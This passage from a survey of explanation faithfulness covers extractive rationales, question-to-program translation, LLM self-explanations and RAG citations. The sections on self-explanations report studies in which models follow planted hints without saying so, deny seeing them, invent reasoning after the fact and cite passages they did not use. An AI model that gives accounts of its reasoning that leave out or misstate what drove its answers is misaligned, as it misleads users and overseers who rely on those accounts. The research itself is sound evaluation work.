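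*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily such extracts pass a test. From each text, the researchers picked words statistically typical of the model's predicted label, without examining how the model had reached that prediction. EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluator model to detect encoded labels, failed to flag these extracts at any length from 10 to 100 tokens.

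Training the evaluator on the extracts would make them familiar inputs, but *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that a retrained evaluator can learn a code based on the positions of the removed words and then give high scores to the method that produced the code. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) adds that a selection can also encode the values of the words it leaves out, and reports no known method that guarantees against either kind of leakage.

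Changing the original text tests the selector directly. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, for example "story" with "narrative", and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. In the first model, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. After studying ten examples, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and edited sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing.

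These results have led to opposite recommendations. Zheng and colleagues want to keep selection before prediction but require a selector that people can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg would have the model predict from the full text first, then look for an extract that leads it to the same label. The extract could no longer distort the prediction or reduce accuracy. But it would show only that these words support the label, which is weaker than showing that the model used nothing else.

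### Writing a reason, then predicting

When no part of the input contains the reason for a label, a pipeline can have one model write a reason and another predict the label from that reason alone. *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language* (Wiegreffe, 2022) compared this design with a single model that gives a label followed by a reason. Both designs used T5, a language model from Google, on tasks that included common-sense questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

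The single model predicted labels more accurately than the pipeline. Its reasons also made it easier for a separate model to recover the label, which is unsurprising, since a model that has already produced a label can write a reason to fit it. The more informative reasons therefore came from the design that did not guarantee that the label depended on them.

Wiegreffe also tested reasons written by people. On some datasets, a model predicted the label much more accurately from the reason and the original input together than from the reason alone, so even a good reason did not always contain enough information. People leave out what their readers can already see. For example, "The second clause is more specific" may be an excellent reason for choosing between two clauses, but it doesn't include what the clauses say.

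The design therefore suits tasks in which a reason can restate all the decisive evidence. For example, "the pipe burst suddenly" is probably enough to label the policyholder's claim. For a question with several answer options, the reason may have to repeat the question and the options, so the second model receives much of the original input again. The first model can also put the label in the reason, as in "this is an escape of water". The second model then only has to copy it, and the reason completely determines the output without explaining it.

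### Translating a question into a program

Passing on a program solves the problem of explaining the second stage, which the other designs leave open, because that stage is no longer a neural network. A language model translates the question into code or a logical formula, and a solver, a conventional program with fixed rules, works out the answer. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a 2023 method, uses this design to guarantee that the translated steps explain the solver's answer.

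Suppose the policyholder asks: "My repair cost 640 euros. You pay 80% of the cost above the first 100 euros. How much will I get?" The language model writes:

```
cost = 640
excess = 100
share = 0.8
payout = share * cost - excess
```

The computer runs this correctly and returns 0.8 × 640 − 100 = 412. But the insurer should subtract the 100 euros before taking 80%, which gives 0.8 × (640 − 100) = 432. The program doesn't match the meaning of the sentence, and the error costs her 20 euros.

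The program perfectly explains the answer 412, because it predicts exactly what any change to its numbers will do. If the excess were 150 euros, for instance, the payout would fall to 362. But the program doesn't explain why the language model put the subtraction last. The model may have misinterpreted "above the first 100 euros", or reproduced a formula that is common in its training data.

Like a dominant selector, the model could also have worked out the answer first and then written a program to produce it. In the extreme case, the program is just `payout = 412`. The solver would run it faithfully, but the run would not show how the model calculated 412.

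Names can mislead as well. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss neural module networks, which chain together small neural networks named for their tasks. Other researchers had called these chains unfaithful when a component did not do what its name suggested. In ordinary code, the minus sign always subtracts, so only names that the language model chooses can have this problem. The model might write `sudden(leak)` in a logical formula for a pipe that had been dripping for months. The solver would not detect the mistake, just as the rule in the claims pipeline does not detect a wrong label.

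Checking final answers can miss translation errors. The faulty program is off by 20% of the excess, so it gives the right payout for every policy with no excess. It would look reliable on a test set made up mostly of such policies. An engineer should compare the program itself with what the question means, either by having an expert read it or by running it with many different values.

To find out what the translation depended on, she has to edit the question. If she changes "80%" to "half", only the value of `share` should change. If she changes the policyholder's name, the program should stay the same. If the formula changes instead, the name influenced the payout even though it appears nowhere in the program. With an extract, she would edit the unselected words and rerun the selector.

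A program still has a practical advantage over an extract because the misreading is visible in it. The policyholder can compare the line that calculates the payout with her policy and object that the subtraction comes too late. She does not need to know why the model made the mistake, but she must be able to see and read the program.

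## Explanations that language models write about themselves

When a language model explains a label by writing "The damage came from a pipe that burst suddenly", that sentence may or may not describe what the label depended on. A program reliably explains a computer's answer because the computer runs it to get that answer, but a model does not get the label by running its explanation. Researchers test self-explanations mostly by checking whether the model behaves as the text implies.

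### Why the text and the computation can differ

A language model first learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote, including their explanations. Developers then train it to produce answers that people rate highly or that turn out to be correct. Neither kind of training normally compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer, so a convincing explanation earns the same reward whether or not it describes that computation accurately. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models tend to agree with their users, which makes people more likely to accept the explanations.

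Even a model with a perfect incentive to explain itself accurately would have trouble putting its computation into sentences. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes this computation as parallel. A model may recall a fact, apply a rule of thumb and carry out a calculation at once, but a written explanation goes step by step and can describe at most one of these paths.

The steps can also form a valid proof without being how the model found the answer, as *State over Tokens* (2025) points out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a maths problem and a suggestion that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine of 0.8 led to 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to produce the 0.8. In other cases, a written step contains an error that the model silently corrects later,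 so a reader who followed the steps literally would get a different answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of its own decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt it, because a model writes an explanation by the same process as any other text and has no record of how it reached the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy argue in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that the same weights produce the decision and the explanation, so the explanation could draw on the decision process or simulate it. An explanation may also match the decision without self-knowledge, if the model imitates people well enough both when it decides and when it explains.

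### Reasons after the answer and reasoning before it

The language model in the claims pipeline writes its reason after the label, so the reason cannot have influenced the label. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long reasoning of this kind before every answer.

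*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning from whether that reasoning reports what the answer depended on. Suppose the model writes, "The pipe burst, so this is an escape of water." If the engineer changes "burst" to "dripped" and the label changes, the label depends on the reasoning. But the model, like a dominant selector, may have focused on the burst pipe only because the letter mentions a weekend, and the reasoning doesn't mention the weekend.

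Reasoning written before the answer may be more faithful than reasons given afterwards. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, using questions about social stereotypes and medical exam questions. They changed concepts in each question, such as a person's gender, and correlated the effects on the answer with the importance that the explanation gave to those concepts. With a standard step-by-step prompt, the correlation was higher for reasoning written beforehand in five of six comparisons. For GPT-4.1-mini on the stereotype questions, it was 0.61, against 0.42 for reasons given afterwards.

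That difference could be chance. Each score is based on only 20 questions, and the 90% confidence intervals run from 0.32 to 0.91 and from 0.12 to 0.71. Another prompt that put the reasoning first scored just 0.25, so the wording of the request may matter as much as the order.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test gives the model a reason that the tester knows about. She asks for the label, then asks again after adding "A colleague thinks this is a slow leak." If the label changes to "slow leak", she checks whether the explanation mentions the colleague. The result is

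admission rate = (cases that mention the hint) / (cases in which the hint changed the answer).

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing explanations with planted cues to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They attributed a suggested answer to an expert, for example, or made the position of an option reveal the answer. The models often followed these cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

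*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by researchers at Anthropic in 2025, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

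Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the kind of hint. When a hint appealed to somebody's opinion, models failed to mention it in 46% of cases. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

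These percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the opinion hints, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance.

In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that reasoning often repeats parts of the prompt and final answers are shorter. Either way, a policyholder who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites more serious cases, in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had influenced their answer.

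The admission rate leaves out cases where the hint made no difference, so a model that mentioned every hint would score 100%. It also covers only the factor that the tester planted. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that more capable models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A low number of unmentioned hints may therefore mean that the model is harder to mislead, rather than that its explanations have improved.

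### Changing the input and checking the reason

A tester can also change the ordinary content of an input. McMillan and colleagues recount a study in which models chose between two candidates for a nursing job. The models consistently preferred the woman and cited her qualifications. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, the models still preferred the woman, who now had the qualifications originally given to the man. Gender had therefore influenced the choice, although the explanations never mentioned it.

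To score explanations over many such changes, Cheah and colleagues use a correlation,

Phi-CCT = Corr(I, M),

where I is 1 if the change altered the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the change. Suppose an engineer inserts a word into each of 100 letters, and 50 of the insertions alter the label. The explanations mention 40 of these 50 words and 15 of the 50 that made no difference. The correlation is then about 0.50. A model that mentioned every inserted word would get no credit, which fixes one weakness of the admission rate.

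The score still depends on how the tester detects a mention. Cheah and colleagues search for forms of the inserted word, so they may miss a synonym. Mayne and colleagues object that changing one thing at a time cannot show how factors work together, and that artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as medically inconsistent descriptions of patients.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy ask the model to propose the change. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a CV for a senior software job. They ask for a minimal edit that would turn the "no" into a "yes", and the model changes a degree in biology to one in computer science. They then submit the edited CV in a new session, because the earlier conversation could bias the model towards "yes". The model answers "yes", so the explanation passes the check. They use similar checks for explanations that list or black out the words a model's decision depends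 on.

The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2 model, proposed edits worked only on film reviews, while lists of important words worked only on two of the other three tasks. For film reviews, the best type of explanation was different for Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

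They also acknowledge that a failed check is hard to interpret, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. A successful check is limited too, because the new degree may be enough to get a "yes" even if the model had rejected the original CV mainly for lack of experience. A model could also pass by blacking out the whole text, though the researchers did not see this happen.

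### Claims about missing text and images

Vision-language models, which take images and text, can describe which of the two they relied on. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested these descriptions on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. For example, a model receives a film's plot summary without the poster and has to name the genres. It also states what it would answer with the poster and whether the summary is sufficient. The researchers then supply both inputs and compare the model's new answer with these statements. The table gives medians across models and missing inputs (image or text).

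| Task | Model predicts a change | Answer changes | Changes for which the model had called its input insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres from a summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Symmetry of a function, as text and as a picture | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Largest flow through a network, as text and as a picture | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Questions about driving, from two sets of cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

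Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, nothing changed.

The difference between the first two columns of percentages exaggerates the problem, because a model has to name one specific answer. Suppose a summary suggests "drama", and the poster could lead to any of ten other answers with a probability of 7% each. The answer will change in 70% of cases, but "drama" is still the most likely single answer at 30%, so a model using the correct probabilities would never predict a change.

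The prompt also included a sentence describing it as normal to repeat the current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that sentence for two models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across several alternative wordings, actual changes still outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 settings.

The claims about sufficiency are stronger evidence, because a model can call its input insufficient without guessing the new answer. For films, claims of insufficiency were usually right, since the answer changed in 77.6% of those cases. But the models made them for only 11.6% of films, so most changes occurred without such a claim.

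The models were also inaccurate when describing evidence they already had. With both the summary and the poster available, neither alone would have led to the same answer for 14.3% of films, according to the models' explanations. When the researchers removed each in turn, the measured figure was 38.0%.

On the driving questions, when the models credited a single set of cameras, it was the set that showed the relevant evidence in 97.3% of cases. When only one set reproduced a model's answer, that set was the right one in 86.9% of cases. The models' descriptions matched the correct evidence more often than their behaviour did, which makes the descriptions plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg raise a similar objection to using human highlights as a standard.

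### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Reasoning that comes before the answer allows a more direct test, because the tester can edit it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

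In one problem, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued from the wrong number and got 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer of 7.2% was also an option and slightly closer to 6%, so its answer depended on the corrupted text.

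The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, where 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
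| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model's answers hardly depended on its written reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning barely improved accuracy, but the answers still depended on it, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its reasoning. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones, possibly because they could answer more questions without it.

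Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model used its written reasoning in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the model was not encoding hidden information in its phrasing, as some jointly trained selectors do. Both results come from a 2023 model with no special training in reasoning.

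Reasoning can also affect the answer without faithfully explaining it. In the maths problem with the suggested answer, changing the cosine from 0.8 might change the final number, but the text would still omit the suggestion that led the model to write 0.8. Conversely, a model that corrects an inserted mistake will seem to ignore its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written to justify an already settled answer can still be faithful, since it may correctly describe why the model settled on that answer.

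Changing how a model reasons can make its answer depend more on the reasoning it writes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a model split a question into smaller ones. Mistakes in this kind of reasoning changed the final answer much more often than mistakes in an ordinary chain of thought.

Newer studies combine such edits with analysis of the model's internals. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps and tracks the internal states to distinguish a breakdown in the reasoning from a superficial change in the output. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in words how the model's computation develops from layer to layer at each token, then uses features of these descriptions in a classifier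 that detects unfaithful reasoning. The classifier has to learn from examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so the limits of the test used to label them also apply to the classifier.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from what people use explanations for. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They give another language model an input and the answer, then ask it to predict the first model's answer to a related input, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is

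NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If the explanations of claims labels raise the accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. They have eliminated 30% of the observer's errors.

The related inputs came from real data sets about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. In most of these data sets, the inputs in each pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs and averaged the results over five observers. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37% and a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Using the models' reasoning instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

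NSG varied widely between tasks, at 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when it could have swerved into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. But features such as sex and race were not generally the main source of misleading explanations. In an income-prediction task, the main sources were education and occupation.

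A good explanation of the task could help the observer even if it reveals nothing specific about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. This is consistent with a small amount of self-knowledge, but the other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Any competent model that gave the same answer could therefore have provided most of the help, so a high NSG is weak evidence that a model can report on its own computation.

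### Training for faithful self-explanation

Cheah and colleagues use a test of faithfulness as a training reward. They insert a word or a biased hint into a question and check whether it changes the model's answer. The model then explains its answer and earns a reward if

mention = influence,

which means that it should mention the insertion if and only if it changed the answer. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, on equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions, so always or never mentioning them would earn only half the reward.

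Before training, the correlation between influence on the answer and mention in the explanation was near zero. After training, it rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 with biased hints. It reached as high as 0.69 on types of question not included in the training. Models given ordinary training on yes-or-no labels learned to predict whether an insertion would change their answer, but when asked for an explanation, they often still wrote that the word had not affected the decision. A model can thus encode information about its own behaviour and leave it out of its explanations.

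Whether the models learned to disclose influences in general is less clear. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on biased hints, and Qwen showed no transfer. The models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to contain a false mention, but they give readers less context.

Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels afterward. A trained model may respond differently to the same insertion, so part of the measured improvement may come from decisions that moved closer to the old labels. The experiments also reward disclosure of only a single insertion, not of other influences on the answer.

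### Which disagreements come from the tests

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* treats written reasoning as unreliable evidence of how a model works, while Mayne and colleagues see a positive case for self-explanations. The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose a model relies on the description of the pipe in 95 of 100 letters and on a colleague's note in the other five, but its explanations always cite the pipe. An observer who believes them will predict most labels correctly, so the explanations will do well on a prediction test. A test that plants colleagues' notes will show that the explanations never mention the notes.

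The percentages are not directly comparable, because an admission rate of 25% is a share of the cases in which a hint changed the answer, while an NSG of 25% is a share of an observer's errors. The prediction test helps someone who wants to know how a model will treat similar cases. An auditor looking for a forbidden influence, such as gender in hiring, would learn more from a test that changes that factor and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

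These differences explain only part of the disagreement. Even in simple tests, models leave out influences that would matter to the person affected. The optimistic results are averages over ordinary tasks in which a model has no obvious reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say they do not know whether the results would hold for a model trying to conceal its reasons.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests do not suit self-explanations, because language models can violate the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. A model can give different answers to the same input, so one run is weak evidence about its reasoning. It can also react to a missing comma, so inputs that look similar to people may not be similar to the model. When the tester removes the evidence, the model may answer from parametric memory, or refuse because the text has become unnatural.

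These objections call for better tests, but none rules out testing. Repeated runs can measure randomness. Mayne and colleagues calculated how well an observer could do by knowing each model's most likely answer to every question. On that basis, randomness explains about a third of the shortfall from a perfect NSG for Qwen 3 32B and a seventh for Gemma 3 27B. Prompts do affect results, since asking for a report lowered the median task performance of the eight open models that Javadov and colleagues tested by 3.6 percentage points. But when they repeated their main comparison with the same prompt on both sides, most of the gap remained. On parametric memory, Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if an explanation cites certain words and the answer stays the same without them, this can itself be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

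They recommend also judging self-explanations by whether people can act on them. For example, a doctor could weigh an explanation as an argument before making her own diagnosis. For that use, it matters more that the argument is sound than that it is faithful. But they also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These claims can both be right, because the doctor can check an argument without knowing why the model made it, while someone repairing the model needs to know why.

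### When a later stage uses the reason

In the claims pipeline, no later stage uses the reason. If another model received it as input, the reason would become a cause of the final output, even if it was wrong about what caused the label.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding written reasons to the solved examples in a model's prompt. The reasons were written by a person, the same model or a different model. On tasks where the model chose a label, adding reasons often improved accuracy, and those from a different model often worked well. On maths problems, the effect depended more on the model being prompted and on who had written the reasons.

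Selecting the model's most faithful reasons produced only small gains on average, and sometimes made the results worse. Two measures of faithfulness often led to different selections. The examples were questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, and the researchers had it write new reasons for the correct answers. These new reasons worked better on average than its explanations of its own wrong answers. Usefulness to a later stage is therefore separate from faithfulness, and an engineer who selects reasons for their effect on accuracy may end up with ones that never explained any decision.

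A later stage can also make a faithful explanation unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model asked to put technical explanations into plain words may leave out causes or invent them. For example, it might turn an attribution of 0.41 for "burst" and 0.22 for "pipe" into "The label depended only on the word 'burst'."

Something that influences one agent's conclusion can also affect agents that receive that conclusion. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) exposed one agent to coordinated outside comments that shifted its judgement, then passed its conclusion to further agents. When those agents could not see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs, so nearly half remained. If the last agent explains its judgement by citing the conclusion it received, that may be a faithful account of its own stage, but it omits the influence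 of the comments, which the agent could not have reported because it never received them.

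## Citations in retrieval pipelines

The language model in the claims pipeline cites clause 12 for the label "escape of water". The policyholder can check in her policy that the clause covers burst pipes, but she cannot check whether the model used the clause to choose the label.

### How a retrieval pipeline produces citations

The claims pipeline uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer with retrieved text in its prompt. Developers first split their documents into passages, often of about 100 tokens. The retriever selects a few passages for each question, as it selected clauses 12 and 17 for the letter. A program then numbers these passages and adds them to the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite them.

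The model predicts a citation marker such as "[1]" in the same way as any other text. The program does not record which passage influenced which sentence, so nothing ensures that the marker points to the right passage.

Other systems write the answer first and then search for supporting passages. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in producing the answer. Citations that the model writes along with its answer may be faithful, but are not guaranteed to be.

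### Correct and faithful citations

A citation may mean that the passage supports the sentence, or that the sentence came from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence. They call it faithful if the passage was also among those retrieved and causally influenced the sentence.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the first passage says it is Berlin. If the model takes its answer from that passage and cites it, the citation is faithful. The model could produce the same text by answering from memory and then looking for a passage that agrees, but the citation would then be unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this way of citing post-rationalisation. It can also lead to an incorrect citation, for instance if the model cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

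The difference matters most when documents change. Suppose the model labels burst pipes "escape of water" because most home insurance covers them, and cites clause 12 because the clause mentions pipes. All its citations are correct until the insurer amends clause 12 to exclude homes that have been empty for more than a day. The model may then keep citing the clause for claims it no longer covers, and checking the old citations would not have revealed this risk.

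Most evaluations measure only correctness, often with an entailment checker, a classifier that estimates whether a passage implies a sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks in which the cited web pages supported the claims in 78% of cases for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Neither figure measures how many of the supported claims came from the cited pages.

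*CiteEval* (2025), another evaluation method, cannot detect post-rationalisation because of how its instructions define the model's own knowledge. The judge may attribute a sentence to that knowledge only if it cannot be found in, or inferred from, the question, the passages or the rest of the answer. The judge will therefore classify a fact the model recalled as retrieved if it also appears in a passage.

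Fabricated citations are a separate problem from post-rationalised ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's academic references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Newer models fabricate fewer references. A reader can discover a fabricated source by failing to find it, but checking the source doesn't expose a post-rationalised citation, because the cited passage exists and supports the claim.

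### Planting a phrase in another passage

Researchers can test whether a citation is faithful by adding irrelevant material to the prompt. If the answer stays the same, the definition of a faithful citation implies that the citation should too.

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different passage. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

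The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The often-quoted result that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful comes from this experiment.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

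They also added a control that the original study lacked, which measures how often the model cites the passage without the planted words. The effect of planting is

P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

For a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the second probability is zero because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model, which always chose the most probable next token, repeats its original answer. The control matters more for passages that the answer had cited for another sentence. Counting every citation of such a passage gives rates of 79% to 90% with planting and 100% without it, because the researchers chose passages that the model had already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

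Their main results concern retrieved passages that the answer had not cited:

| Questions | Sentences tested | Citation moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (questions about web texts) | 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for the first three rows, which use Wikipedia, at roughly one citation in seven. The combined figure for those rows is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The much lower rate for web texts could be due to the passages or to the longer answers, and four datasets are not enough to tell.

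### Why the planting results differ

Different counting methods explain part of the gap between 57% and 14.0% on Natural Questions. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If the excluded cases had all counted as unmoved citations, Wallat and colleagues' 57% would have been 36% to 40%. The missing control cannot explain the gap, because the control is zero for passages that the answer had not cited.

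The citation formats differ too. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so an altered passage can gain a citation without the original losing one. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original to be cited. Cohere's prompt also made Command R+ choose which documents to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write it again with them, which may lead the model to match passages to an answer it has already written. The models and planted phrases also differ, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

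### Whether a moved citation shows that the passage was unused

In the Ledger example, Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a source it had not used. This is a reasonable reading of the second answer, since a cartoon plot with four extra words is an unlikely source for a film actor's name. But this does not show that the first answer came from memory. The model may have taken the actor's name from the article both times, then chosen its citation by looking for matching words. In that case, the article influenced both answers, and the original citation was faithful by luck.

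Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could instead count as following the instructions, because the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages and the altered passage contains words of the answer after planting. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a preference for text in that position could have contributed.

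A citation that doesn't move during the planting test also proves little about where the answer came from, because a model that answers from memory and then carefully looks for the passage with the best support would pass every time. The test therefore measures how easily matching words can attract a citation. To find out where the answer came from, researchers have to change the evidence for it.

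### Replacing a fact and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false value, and from parametric memory if it repeated the original. They discarded cases where the new answer contained neither value or the question contained the original one.

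For example, the model's answer to the policyholder might cite clause 12 for a payout limit of 5,000 euros. The engineer changes the limit in the clause to 3,500 euros and runs the query again. If the new answer still gives 5,000 euros and cites clause 12, that number cannot have come from the edited clause.

Changing a single value leaves the rest of the passage intact. According to *MemoReason*, some earlier benchmarks regenerated whole passages, which can also change the sentence structure and the position of the evidence. The answer might then change for reasons unrelated to the changed fact.

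Abbas and colleagues put 800 questions to each of six models. These are the results for ASQA, a set of factual questions that need longer answers:

| Model | Decided claims | Answered from memory | Objected to the altered source (share of all records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 498 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 417 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 456 | 8.3% | 0% |
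| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 426 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 420 | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 446 | 15.7% | 0.9% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, though the differences between the three largest are less certain. Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model of similar size. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. For example, when asked who played Snowman in "Smokey and the Bandit", the 7-billion-parameter model dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although the date in the altered passages was 1952.

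Answers that pass this test can still be obviously false. The same model answered that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, because the altered passage gave that year. The citation is faithful and the passage supports the answer.

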